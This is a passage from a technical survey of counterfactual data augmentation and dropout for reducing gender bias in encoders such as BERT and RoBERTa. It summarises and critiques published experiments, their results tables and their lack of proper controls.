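Lu and colleagues' exception for proper nouns changes these counts. Suppose that 50 of the 80 male doctors and 10 of the 20 female doctors are named, so their pronouns stay the same in the copies. The two-sided corpus then has 80 + 50 + 10 = 140 sentences with "he" and 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 with "she". The share of "he" drops from 80% to 70% instead of to 50%.

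Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the exception can reinforce bias. In their example, "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy repeats the link between "he" and "executive". This raises the raw count, but masked-word training depends on the proportion of such sentences that use "he", which stays the same. The exception therefore weakens the treatment but doesn't strengthen the association.

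Their remedy is to swap the names too. From US records they took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender and paired them by two criteria. Partners should be about equally common, since swapping a very common male name for a rare female one would make the rare name a new marker of male contexts. They should also be about equally specific to one gender. If "Taylor", which both men and women use, were paired with "John", the swap would often turn one man into another. They chose the pairing that minimises the total distance between partners on a plot of male against female bearers. They used a separate name-recognition program to distinguish names such as "Rose" and "Mark" from the ordinary words.

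Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this on word2vec's fixed vectors, so the results do not carry over directly to encoders. They took the 1,000 most gendered words and measured how cleanly these still separated into male and female clusters. Substitution that included name swaps lowered that measure by 58% on newspaper text and 39% on Wikipedia, significantly more than any method without them. Much of the bias remained, however, and a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of strongly gendered words on Wikipedia.

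A list of names sorted by gender is also specific to one country. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's name in English, German and Spanish.

### Gaps and errors in the term list

The quality of the swap is limited by the word list. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that different spellings ("mum" and "mom") complicate the pairing, and that words such as "breastfeed" have no sensible partner. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list lacked "himself" and "herself", so "Laura … teaching herself some Python" became "Anthony … teaching herself some Python". Words with two meanings cause worse errors. In one example, a woman's bachelor's and master's degrees in accountancy became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

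A badly chosen word pair can also leave a word's gender imbalance in place. Lu and colleagues' list includes manager–manageress and governor–matron. Suppose "manager" occurs with "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. The swap replaces the noun along with the pronoun, so the copies contain "manageress" with "she" 80 times and with "he" 20 times. Only the original sentences contain "manager", so its pronouns are still split 80 to 20. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to this pair because it perpetuates a male reading of a word that has become neutral. A list should therefore leave out a pair if its "masculine" word now covers everyone.

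Refining the swap can make it less effective, though. Lu and colleagues compared their careful swap, which makes exceptions for proper nouns, with a naive one that replaces every listed word. On a small recurrent language model, the naive swap cut their bias score by 85% and the careful one by 46%, and neither made the model's predictions much worse. Part of that gap arises because the test sentences used the same naive swap as the training text. On two systems for resolving pronouns, the careful swap still cut bias by 66% and 68%, with accuracy within 0.2 points of the original. None of these three models was a pretrained encoder, and the swapped text was their main training data.

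### Languages with grammatical gender

English marks gender on few words apart from pronouns. In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the noun in gender, so making *el ingeniero experto* (the skilled engineer) feminine requires changing all three words, to *la ingeniera experta*. Changing only the noun gives the ungrammatical *el ingeniera experto*.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps:

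1. Parse the sentence to find which words depend on which, and record each word's dictionary form, gender and number.
2. Change the gender of one noun that denotes a person.
3. Work out which other words must change with it.
4. Generate the new form of each changed word from its dictionary form.

The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags *m* of all the words:

*P*(*m*) ∝ Π φ(*mᵢ*) · ψ(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*),

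where the product runs over the links in the parse. The factor ψ, learned from annotated sentences, is large when two linked words agree in the way the language requires, and φ favours leaving a tag as it was. The most probable set of tags is the one that restores agreement with the fewest unnecessary changes.

The method produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but it missed about a quarter of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It may change "engineer" but leave "writer" masculine in *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and writer), because two nouns joined by "and" need not share a gender. It also cannot distinguish between *alemán* meaning a German man and *alemán* meaning the German language.

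Zmigrod and colleagues then trained recurrent language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". Their method reduced the imbalance by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Naive swapping reduced it in only some of the languages, and it led the Spanish model to give the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than the correct *el ingeniero bueno*.

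Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried the simpler word swap on encoders for Maltese, a Semitic language with extensive gender agreement. They collected 411,000 sentences that the encoders had not seen. They machine-translated an English list of term pairs, and a linguist corrected the translations. Some pairs were dropped, for instance because "gal" and "chick" have the same Maltese translation, and 193 remained. The swap altered 17.4% of the sentences, close to the 18.3% in a comparable English corpus. In a sample of 200 rewritten sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors, and there were too many sentences to correct by hand. Galea and Borg then trained each encoder for five epochs on the original and rewritten sentences together.

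| Encoder | CrowS-Pairs before | After | SEAT before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu (Maltese) | 55.40 | 49.19 | 0.530 | 0.460 |
| mBERTu (multilingual, adapted to Maltese) | 51.20 | 48.83 | 0.540 | 0.462 |
| BERT (English) | 60.50 | 55.60 | 0.620 | 0.752 |
| mBERT (multilingual, tested in English) | 52.53 | 50.72 | 1.030 | 0.563 |

All the CrowS-Pairs scores fell, and the two Maltese ones ended slightly below the ideal of 50. SEAT scores improved for three encoders but got worse for English BERT, although Galea and Borg write that both scores fell for the English and Maltese models. Their version of CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, so its scores probably reflect more than gender bias.

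A second experiment in the same paper makes the cause less certain. Galea and Borg also trained the encoders on the unswapped sentences with different dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). CrowS-Pairs scores also fell for all four encoders, and for mBERT they fell more than with swapping. For BERTu, the score fell by 6.2 points with swapping and 1.5 with dropout, which is some evidence that the swapped words matter, even with errors in a quarter of the rewrites. But neither score measures whether the encoder also learned the errors, as Zmigrod and colleagues' Spanish model did.

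### Letting a model write the copies

A neural network can learn to rewrite whole passages, which removes much of the need for lists and grammar rules. But training data is scarce because few texts exist in two versions that differ only in gender.

Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers, who produced 98,583 rewritten passages over five months. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and most of the others changed race or age. The researchers then trained a network on these passages, which they call the perturber. It takes a passage, one word in it and a target such as "man", and rewrites everything that refers to the same person as that word. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", it wrote "his friends cheek", where a rule-based tool wrote "him friends cheek". It also leaves references to other people unchanged. In a passage that mentions King Victor's mother, it kept "mother",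 which a word list would have changed to "father". On held-out passages, the perturber's versions differed from the human ones by 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based tools.

To test whether better rewriting makes a better encoder, Qian and colleagues pretrained FairBERTa, a copy of RoBERTa, from scratch on rewritten text. On the smaller of two corpora, its CrowS-Pairs gender score was 51.9, against 52.3 for RoBERTa trained on the original text, a difference of one pair. Another benchmark, HolisticBias, compares the probabilities that a model gives to template sentences with different descriptions of people. The share of gender comparisons with a significant difference fell from 36.1% to 19.9% on the smaller corpus, but only from 40.6% to 35.7% on the larger one. Average accuracy on six standard language tasks stayed within 0.4 points of RoBERTa's. These results support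 the rewritten text as pretraining material, but the experiment used 256 graphics processors for 500,000 steps, far more computation than a small intermediate stage would use.

Tokpo and Calders built their training pairs without human writers. They used a dictionary to swap gendered words, had one model blank out any word that looked improbable in its context, and had a second model fill the blanks. A third model discarded copies whose gender had not changed. They then trained a generator on the remaining pairs, with a penalty whenever its output still read as the original gender.

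The generator offered little gain over a good dictionary. Tokpo and Calders trained BERT classifiers on swapped biographies from a version of Bias in Bios that they had deliberately made more imbalanced. The true positive rate gap between men and women was 0.105 with the original text, 0.065 with a dictionary without names, 0.045 with names and 0.043 with the generator. In a test for toxic language in online comments, the dictionary with names did better than the generator, at 0.021 against 0.039. Adding names to the dictionary also brought nearly all the improvement in fluency on the biographies. The generator sometimes changed details it should have kept, as when it turned "her Bachelor of Nursing" into "his Master of Nursing" in one biography.

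Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, raise a different objection, that swapped text makes an encoder worse at modelling language because it differs from the pretraining text. They swap the words first, then ask Llama-3-8B, a much larger language model, to rephrase each copy with more context. Some rephrasings are too complex for a small encoder to learn from, so they filter them by semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. To calculate it, they sample several rephrasings, group those that imply one another, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups. They discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30%, and train on the rest. They report that BERT and four other models kept their language modelling ability and lost more bias than with ordinary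 CDA.

However, the added context weakens CDA's guarantee of balance. A plain copy differs from its original only in gender, so the counts must balance. Llama may have its own gender associations. If it gives the female surgeon a family and the male surgeon a prize, it introduces a correlation that the original text lacked.

### Choosing different text instead

Another way to change the proportions is to train on text written with more attention to women. In *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, Faber (2026) continued the masked-word training of BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on 1.26 million words from the feminist magazine *LOVER*. Such text is grammatical, and nobody has falsified its facts.

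Faber tested 500 occupations in the sentence "___ is a(n) [occupation]" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means balance. The mean ratio fell from 109.9 to 2.7 and the median from 56.3 to 1.9. The number of occupations for which "he" was more likely fell from 491 to 317. With "The ___ is a(n) [occupation]" and the words "man" and "woman", the mean ratio fell from 43.2 to 6.4, but "man" was still more likely for 493 occupations, the same number as before. Accuracy at recognising names hardly changed.

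The reduction is large, but it may have little to do with occupations, since only 151 of the 500 appear in the magazine. BERTje had favoured "he" in almost every case, while the magazine uses *zij* (she) about as often as *hij* (he) and also contains 9,162 instances of *ze*, which can mean "she" or "they". A general rise in the probability of "she" would lower most of the ratios regardless of what the articles contained. It would also strengthen any existing preference for "she", and for "fashion model" the ratio in favour of "she" did rise from 9.8 to 35.1. Swapping would have moved that ratio towards balance. Faber did not train on a non-feminist corpus of the same size for comparison, or test a fine-tuned system.

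In an earlier Dutch experiment by Nastas (2025), which Faber describes, further training on children's stories reduced BERTje's bias significantly, but training on the same stories with substitution applied did not. Faber suggests that the stories were already fairly balanced, so swapping put some bias back, or that swapping added grammatical errors. The test set was small and resembled the stories in style, so the result is weak evidence against swapping in general, but it does show the value of training on the unaltered corpus as a control.

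### Adding "they"

To cover neutral terms, the list would need triples such as he/she/they and father/mother/parent. The doctor in the earlier example would then have 100 sentences with each pronoun. Replacing "she" with "they" is awkward because the verb may also have to change, as when "she was" becomes "they were". Replacing "they" with "he" or "she" is even harder because "they" may refer to several people.

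Qian and colleagues' perturber accepts "non-binary/underspecified" as a target, so it doesn't need the list. They combined the two categories because English often doesn't distinguish them. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers may be non-binary, of mixed gender or of unknown gender. Training on such text exposes an encoder to "they" in more contexts, but not necessarily as a particular non-binary person's pronoun. A dedicated gender-neutral singular pronoun, such as Swedish *hen*, would avoid confusion with the plural.

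Bartl and Leavy (2024) replaced gendered words with neutral ones throughout, turning "spokesman" into "spokesperson" and singular pronouns into "they". This reduced measured bias in most cases, though the results depended on the model, the measure and the length of training. In the doctor example, the 80 uses of "he" and 20 of "she" would all become "they". The new text trains the encoder on neutral language but contains no evidence about how to divide the remaining probability between "he" and "she".

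## Continuing masked-word training on the balanced text

An engineer loads an encoder's published weights, including the layer that predicts hidden words, and resumes masked-word training on the balanced text, hiding 15% of the tokens as in pretraining. This training adjusts weights throughout the network, while adapters, which need fewer computing resources, leave most of the weights unchanged.

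Masking the pronoun in "The surgeon washed her hands" and in its swapped copy trains the encoder to give "her" and "his" more equal probabilities. Masking "surgeon" instead makes the probability of that word more similar in sentences about women and men. Most of the masked words are unrelated to gender, and predicting them helps the encoder keep its general command of the language.

### How long to train

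Published recipes differ mainly in the amount of text and training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT's smaller version. At the other extreme, in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt trained a single encoder on GAP, a corpus of 4,454 Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns. In the table, a step is one update of the weights.

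| Experiment | Encoder | Text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues, name swaps | BERT, larger version | Original sentences and copies with different names | 100,000 steps |
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT, smaller version, 25 copies | Webster and colleagues' gender-swapped text | 50,000 steps |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa | 10% of Wikipedia, originals and swapped copies | 2,000 steps of 512 sequences |
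| Bartl and colleagues | BERT, smaller version | GAP, with substitution of gendered words and names | 3 passes, one sentence per step |
| Hossain and colleagues | BERT in both sizes, DistilBERT | About 6,500 news sentences per word pair | 200 passes, 32 sentences per step |

Both Meade and colleagues' and Hossain and colleagues' training runs process more than a million sequences. But Hossain and colleagues' run repeats the same few thousand sentences 200 times, which makes them easier for the network to memorise.

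The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Sellam and colleagues pretrained their encoders at a rate of 10⁻⁴. Bartl and colleagues started further training at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and Hossain and colleagues at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and both lowered the rate during the run. Lower rates reduce the risk of overwriting what the encoder learned in pretraining.

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to stop training. Meade and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance. Hossain and colleagues tracked the MALoR score during training to see whether it settled. After some sharp spikes, it settled for both sizes of BERT, but it kept fluctuating for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They also reported MALoR as their result, so the test was not fully independent of the training. Holding out some occupations for the final test would have avoided this.

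The stopping point matters most for one-sided CDA, which trains only on the swapped copies. Webster and colleagues tried it as an extra training phase on public models and found larger shifts than with two-sided CDA, but the scores sometimes went past zero, an over-correction expected from the counts. For example, the correlation on Winogender could turn negative, which means that the system linked "she" less readily to occupations where women are more common. An engineer could try to stop training when the associations are balanced, but "nurse" and "surgeon" may not reach balance at the same step.

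### Raising dropout instead of changing the text

Webster and colleagues also tried a method that needs no swapped text. Dropout is a standard way to keep large networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, it sets a random share *p* of the values at certain points in the network to zero and enlarges the others to keep the average the same:

*x*′ = 0 with probability *p*, and *x* / (1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*.

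BERT normally applies dropout with *p* = 0.10 to its attention weights and hidden activations. The attention weights determine how much each token's vector draws on every other token, and the hidden activations are the numbers that pass through the layers. Webster and colleagues raised the rate to 0.15 for the attention weights and 0.20 for the hidden activations, then trained the larger public BERT for another 100,000 steps on a random sample of ordinary Wikipedia. The public ALBERT models use no dropout, so the researchers added it at 0.05 in both places.

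They reasoned that attention reinforces associations between words, so interrupting it might weaken them. In the surgeon sentence, the connection between the blank and "surgeon" becomes less dependable, and the model has to rely more on the other words. The method requires no list of gendered words, so it could weaken associations that nobody has thought to look for, but it could also weaken useful ones.

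However, dropout doesn't change the proportions of male and female pronouns in the text. If the model can't use "surgeon", its best estimate of the probability of "his" is how often "his" appears in such sentences overall, which may be far from half the time. In theory, dropout should therefore bring the predictions for surgeons and nurses closer together without necessarily making "he" and "she" equally likely.

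### Webster and colleagues' results

The table shows Webster and colleagues' results for the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. For the bias measures in the first five rows, lower is better. The last three rows give ordinary performance on the same tasks.

| Measure | BERT, public | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, *r* | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
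| Gendered STS-B, *r* | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Bias in Bios, slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Pronoun resolution, F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| STS-B, correlation with human ratings | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

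Webster and colleagues pretrained the models in the CDA columns from scratch on two-sided text, for a million steps in BERT's case and 125,000 in ALBERT's, so those columns do not show the effect of intermediate training. They continued training from public weights only for the dropout models, the one-sided trials and a separate experiment with names. Later papers often cite the CDA figures to support a short extra training stage, but those figures come from encoders that never went through ordinary pretraining.

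Even for pretraining from scratch, the results are mixed. The STS-B correlation for BERT fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but the standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs was 0.21, so a single system could still have a noticeable correlation in either direction. The fall on Winogender was smaller, from 0.37 to 0.25. The slope on Bias in Bios went from 0.29 to 0.32, which is within the variation between runs but is not an improvement.

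Webster and colleagues advise caution about the Bias in Bios result because they found errors in the dataset's automatically created labels. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other tests, whereas a good score on Bias in Bios requires similar accuracy for men and women. A model might achieve that by using the fact that biographers describe women and men differently. Still, Bias in Bios is the only one of these tests that uses real documents, and neither remedy helped there.

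CDA worked best on tests that used the same list of gendered nouns as its word swaps. The DisCo score for nouns fell from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for names, which the list did not cover, fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. For ALBERT, the names score rose under both remedies while the Winogender correlation fell sharply.

Dropout lowered BERT's Winogender correlation to 0.10 and its DisCo names score to 0.7, but also reduced its pronoun resolution F1 by five points. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Webster and colleagues tried values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for two dropout rates and reported only the combination with the lowest bias scores. A full grid would include BERT's normal setting of 0.10 for both rates. Results from that run would have shown the effect of 100,000 extra steps on ordinary text alone.

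In *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, a post on Google's research blog, Webster (2020) announced the release of a set of the improved encoders. Google named them Zari, after an Afghan Muppet.

### Swapping half the names

To test whether CDA helps with words that the swap misses, Webster and colleagues continued training a public BERT for 100,000 steps on original sentences and copies in which they replaced only names beginning with A to M. The new name had the same gender as the old one in one run, the opposite gender in another, and a random gender in a third. They then ran DisCo separately on names beginning with A to M and names beginning with N to Z.

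| DisCo test | Public model | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the scores also fell for names N–Z and for nouns, which the swap had left alone. Webster and colleagues take this as a sign that CDA weakens the link between a context and a general concept of gender, not only the link to the particular names in the text. The improvements are small, though, and each column reports results for only one trained encoder.

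The same-gender column is harder to explain with the theory behind CDA. Replacing Maria with Anna leaves the proportion of women in every context unchanged, yet the score for names A–M fell from 3.9 to 2.5, slightly more than with opposite-gender names. Something other than gender balance must have caused that fall. Perhaps spreading each context over many names made the names more alike, or the extra training itself lowered the score.

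The order of the last two columns is also surprising. If 80% of the names in some context are male, adding opposite-gender copies lowers the male share to 50%, while adding copies with names of random gender lowers it only to 65%. Based on these shares, opposite-gender replacement should work better, but random replacement gave a score less than half as high.

### Learning the associations again

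Webster and colleagues also examined how bias developed during fine-tuning on the STS-B task, comparing the public BERT with the dropout and CDA versions. They first kept each encoder fixed and trained only the output layer, then let all the weights change. The public model's gender correlation rose with its accuracy, so it picked up the bias as it learned the task. The correlation stayed lower for both treated models throughout. They conclude that fine-tuning reintroduces gendered correlations, but that treating the encoder beforehand makes it more resistant to them.

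In a related experiment, they froze some of BERT's 24 layers so that fine-tuning could not change them, starting with the input embeddings and going up to layer 23. The CDA model had the lowest correlations and was as accurate as the public model however many layers they froze. The dropout model lost accuracy when most layers were frozen, which suggests that the higher dropout removed some useful information from its vectors. Freezing 16 layers was a reasonable compromise for this model because it lowered the correlation and kept most of the accuracy.

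Here too, the CDA model was pretrained from scratch. It had no earlier bias to recover, so its resistance to fine-tuning is weak evidence about an encoder that learned the association and was then briefly trained to correct it. The dropout model is better evidence because it started from public weights, and its correlations were higher than the CDA model's. Both experiments also used a single task, whose training labels are similarity ratings and do little to reward learning which occupations go with which gender.

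### Twenty-five encoders before and after

Another weakness of comparing the public BERT with a model pretrained from scratch is that the two differ in their random starting weights as well as their text. The starting weights alone can change the score considerably. Sellam and colleagues measured the Winogender correlation in 25 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed and found values between about 0.1 and 0.7. Webster and colleagues reported a fall from 0.37 to 0.25, which is small compared with that range, although they measured it in the larger BERT.

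Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each encoder with itself. They trained all 25 copies for another 50,000 steps on the gender-swapped text, then froze each encoder's weights and trained five small pronoun-resolution networks on top of it. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most individual encoders improved. Accuracy on the Winogender sentences hardly changed, going from 62.6% to 62.3%.

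To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of both the encoders and the 60 occupations in the test and recalculated the average change. The change was in the wrong direction in about one sample in a thousand (*p* = 0.001). This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of one encoder, because it applies to the training method in general rather than to one set of weights.

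Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new encoders from scratch on the swapped text. These encoders had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.26 after the short extra stage. The extra stage achieved about 70% of the reduction in correlation from full pretraining, with 2.5% as many steps. The difference between the two averages was not significant (*p* = 0.13), but it would have looked significant (*p* = 0.005) if the analysis had accounted only for the choice of encoders and treated the 60 occupations as fixed. This suggests that 25 encoders are enough to detect fairly small effects, but that using only 60 occupations leaves considerable uncertainty.

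The result does not extend to full fine-tuning, where the encoder's weights change as well.

### A shorter run on three kinds of encoder

Meade and colleagues used much less training, 2,000 steps on two-sided text, and tested the results on benchmarks that Sellam and colleagues did not use. They also trained a dropout version of each encoder for the same number of steps on unswapped Wikipedia text. The last column gives the GLUE score, which is the average across nine standard language tasks after fine-tuning.

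| Encoder | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language modelling | SEAT, mean effect | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 84.17 | 0.620 | 77.74 |
| BERT with CDA | 59.61 | 83.08 | 0.722 | 77.52 |
| BERT with dropout | 60.66 | 83.04 | 0.765 | 76.28 |
| ALBERT | 59.93 | 89.77 | 0.623 | 79.10 |
| ALBERT with CDA | 55.85 | 77.11 | 0.953 | 78.08 |
| ALBERT with dropout | 58.40 | 77.05 | 0.697 | 73.44 |
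| RoBERTa | 66.32 | 88.93 | 0.940 | 81.28 |
| RoBERTa with CDA | 64.43 | 88.83 | 0.880 | 80.97 |
| RoBERTa with dropout | 66.26 | 88.81 | 1.074 | 79.17 |

CDA lowered BERT's stereotype score by less than one point. The mean SEAT effect worsened from 0.620 to 0.722, mostly because the effect on one of the six tests rose from 0.94 to 1.34. The average GLUE score fell slightly, but without one task, WNLI, it would have risen by almost half a point.

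ALBERT's stereotype score fell by four points, the largest improvement in the table, but its language modelling score fell by more than twelve, so the improvement may only reflect that the encoder got worse at language. The dropout version lost just as much language ability. Over three training runs, the two methods had almost the same average stereotype score, 56.9 for CDA and 57.4 for dropout, so the swapped words probably contributed little to ALBERT's improvement.

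The strongest evidence for CDA in this survey comes from RoBERTa. Over three runs, its stereotype score averaged 64.0 (SD 0.4) with CDA and 66.2 (SD 0.1) with dropout, and its language modelling score was almost unchanged. However, RoBERTa had the highest stereotype score of the three models both before and after the additional training.

The short training may be one reason for these modest results. Sellam and colleagues trained for 25 times as many steps, though probably with smaller batches. But the two teams also used different measures, so these experiments don't show whether Meade and colleagues' encoders would have improved on Winogender, or Sellam and colleagues' on StereoSet.

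### Training on a few thousand sentences

Smaller corpora have produced larger changes in word predictions. Bartl and colleagues measured how much naming an occupation raises or lowers the probability of words such as "woman" or "brother", on the logarithmic scale of Kurita and colleagues. They used US employment statistics to choose 20 occupations held mostly by men, 20 held mostly by women and 20 with about equal numbers of each. The table gives the average of this association before and after training on GAP. Zero means that naming the occupation does not change the probability.

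| Occupations | Female words, before | Female words, after | Male words, before | Male words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Mostly women | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Before training, naming a typically male occupation cut the probability of a female word to about 44% of its usual value (*e*^−0.83 ≈ 0.44). After training, it raised the probability slightly. The gap between female and male words shrank from 0.99 to 0.08 for typically male occupations and from 1.18 to 0.50 for typically female ones. In the balanced group, the original BERT favoured men even though the workforce was evenly split, while the trained model slightly favoured women.

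These are large effects for three passes over a small corpus, but the swapping may not have caused them. GAP already contained as many women as men before Bartl and colleagues altered it, and they did not train an encoder on the unaltered version. Swapping could still have helped where women and men appeared in different occupations, but ordinary BERT might also have changed from training on more sentences about women. Bartl and colleagues suggest that a slight surplus of female names and pronouns after the swap made the female words more sensitive to training.

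The remedy was tested only in English because the bias measure did not work in German. German words for occupations usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and the form determines which gender fits. The measured associations between gender and occupation were therefore almost the same for all three groups of occupations, so the measure could not detect social stereotypes.

Hossain and colleagues report an even larger change from a similarly small corpus. They took sentences from news collections and added a gender-swapped copy of each, making 3,242 pairs for "he" and "she". The MALoR score of BERT's smaller version fell from 1.27 to 0.08 on average over five runs. For "his" and "her" it fell from 2.51 to 0.36, which corresponds to odds of about 1.3 to 1. For men's and women's names, the score fell from 1.37 to 0.44.

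The training and the test used the same 60 occupations, so the figure of 0.08 does not show whether the encoder would treat "astronaut" or "beekeeper" more evenly if those words were not among the 60. Hossain and colleagues kept only news sentences that contained one of the 60 words together with a gendered pronoun or name. The test sentences were about dreams and ambitions, so the encoder did have to apply what it learned to another kind of sentence. Training on 40 occupations and testing on the other 20 would have tested whether the effect extends to new occupations.

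They also trained a separate encoder for each word pair. The 0.08 for "he" and "she" and the 0.36 for "his" and "her" therefore come from different models, and the paper has no results for a single encoder on all three tests. Someone who wants to publish one debiased encoder would need to train it on all the pairs together.

Hossain and colleagues also did not test whether any fine-tuned system became less biased. Their only downstream check was the accuracy of sentiment classification on film reviews, which was 92.3% for the original BERT and 92.4% after the "he" and "she" training. This suggests that the model kept its general ability, but sentiment accuracy does not measure gender bias. It may also miss some of the damage that 200 passes over a small corpus could do to word predictions, since fine-tuning replaces the prediction layer. A language modelling score would have been a more direct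 check, but they did not report one.

They left RoBERTa and ALBERT out of the training because of how these models split up occupation words. This is a limitation of their test more than of CDA, since Meade and colleagues trained both models on swapped text.

### What ordinary text does on its own

Most of these experiments compare a treated encoder with the original, so any difference could come from the swapped words, the additional training, or both. To separate these effects, researchers need a control, a second copy of the encoder trained in the same way on the unaltered text. The effect of the swap is the difference between the two trained copies.

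de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, ran this comparison. They took sentences with gendered pronouns from OntoNotes, a corpus for pronoun resolution, and replaced the names with neutral codes. They then trained one BERT to predict the hidden pronouns in these sentences and another to predict them in the same sentences plus gender-swapped copies. For each encoder, they chose the number of passes that gave the best pronoun predictions on held-out text.

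For the test, they hid the pronouns in WinoBias sentences such as "The receptionist called the doctor and told ___ about a new patient". Either gender is possible here, so they scored the model's choices against two answer keys, one that follows occupational stereotypes ("pro") and one that reverses them ("anti"). With *M* for the F1 score on male pronouns and *F* for female ones, they defined

stereotype = ½ (|*M*pro − *M*anti| + |*F*pro − *F*anti|),

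skew = ½ (|*M*pro − *F*pro| + |*M*anti − *F*anti|).

Stereotype measures how far the choice depends on the occupation. Skew measures a general preference for one gender, whatever the occupation.

| Encoder | Stereotype | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 17.3 | 43.8 |
| After training on unaltered text | 7.9 | 57.2 |
| After training on unaltered and swapped text | 0.1 | 49.8 |

These figures come from applying the paper's formulas to its F1 scores. The paper reverses its skew and stereotype columns for the trained encoders and repeats the mistake in its discussion, where it credits the swapped text with removing the skew when that text removed the stereotype.

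De Vassimon Manela and colleagues lowered BERT's stereotype score from 17.3 to 0.1 by training it on the balanced text. Training on the unaltered text, the control, cut the score by more than half, so the swapped words account for less than half of the fall. Skew after balanced training was higher than in the original BERT but 7 points lower than after training on the unaltered text, a benefit that a simple before-and-after comparison would hide.

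A model can have a low stereotype score and still favor one gender. A model that always answers "he" has a stereotype score of zero, because the occupation makes no difference, but a skew of about 67. The encoder trained on balanced text was close to this, with an F1 of about 65 for male pronouns and 15 for female ones under either answer key. Training on equal numbers of "he" and "she" should have made the two equally likely, and it may have done so on the training sentences. Perhaps the balance did not carry over to the test sentences, which mention occupations, while the training text had codes for names.

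De Vassimon Manela and colleagues also tested the same encoder on sentences in which they replaced the occupations with "person", sorting the sentences by whether they described competent behaviour. The original BERT chose a female pronoun for 16% of both the competent and the incompetent people. After balanced training, it chose one for 28% of the incompetent people but only 14% of the competent ones. This result is tentative because four of the authors judged competence themselves, with only moderate agreement, but it suggests that a test limited to occupations can miss a gender difference that appears elsewhere.

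Meade and colleagues' dropout models are a partial control because they were trained on unswapped Wikipedia text. For BERT, the dropout model had a worse SEAT score than the CDA model (0.765 against 0.722), so the rise from the original 0.620 probably comes from the additional training rather than the swapped words. Both models became better at predicting words in a sample of Wikipedia, which Meade and colleagues attribute to the additional training on similar text. On CrowS-Pairs, the dropout version of BERT improved by five pairs and the CDA version by three.

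A dropout model is an imperfect control because the higher dropout rate may itself affect bias, as Webster and colleagues intended. Sellam and colleagues used neither kind of control. They compared their 25 encoders before and after CDA, so some of the fall from 0.42 to 0.26 could come from the 50,000 extra training steps. Training the pre-CDA encoders for 50,000 more steps on the unswapped sentences would show how much.

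## Training on pairs of sentences that differ in gender

Masked-word training on balanced text treats "The surgeon washed her hands" and its gender-swapped copy as two separate examples. It encourages equal predictions for the blank but doesn't directly train the encoder to give the two sentences similar vectors. A fine-tuned classifier usually reads a single vector for the whole sentence, taken from a marker at the start of the text. If gender should make no difference to the classifier, an obvious alternative is to train the encoder by comparing the vectors of the two versions.

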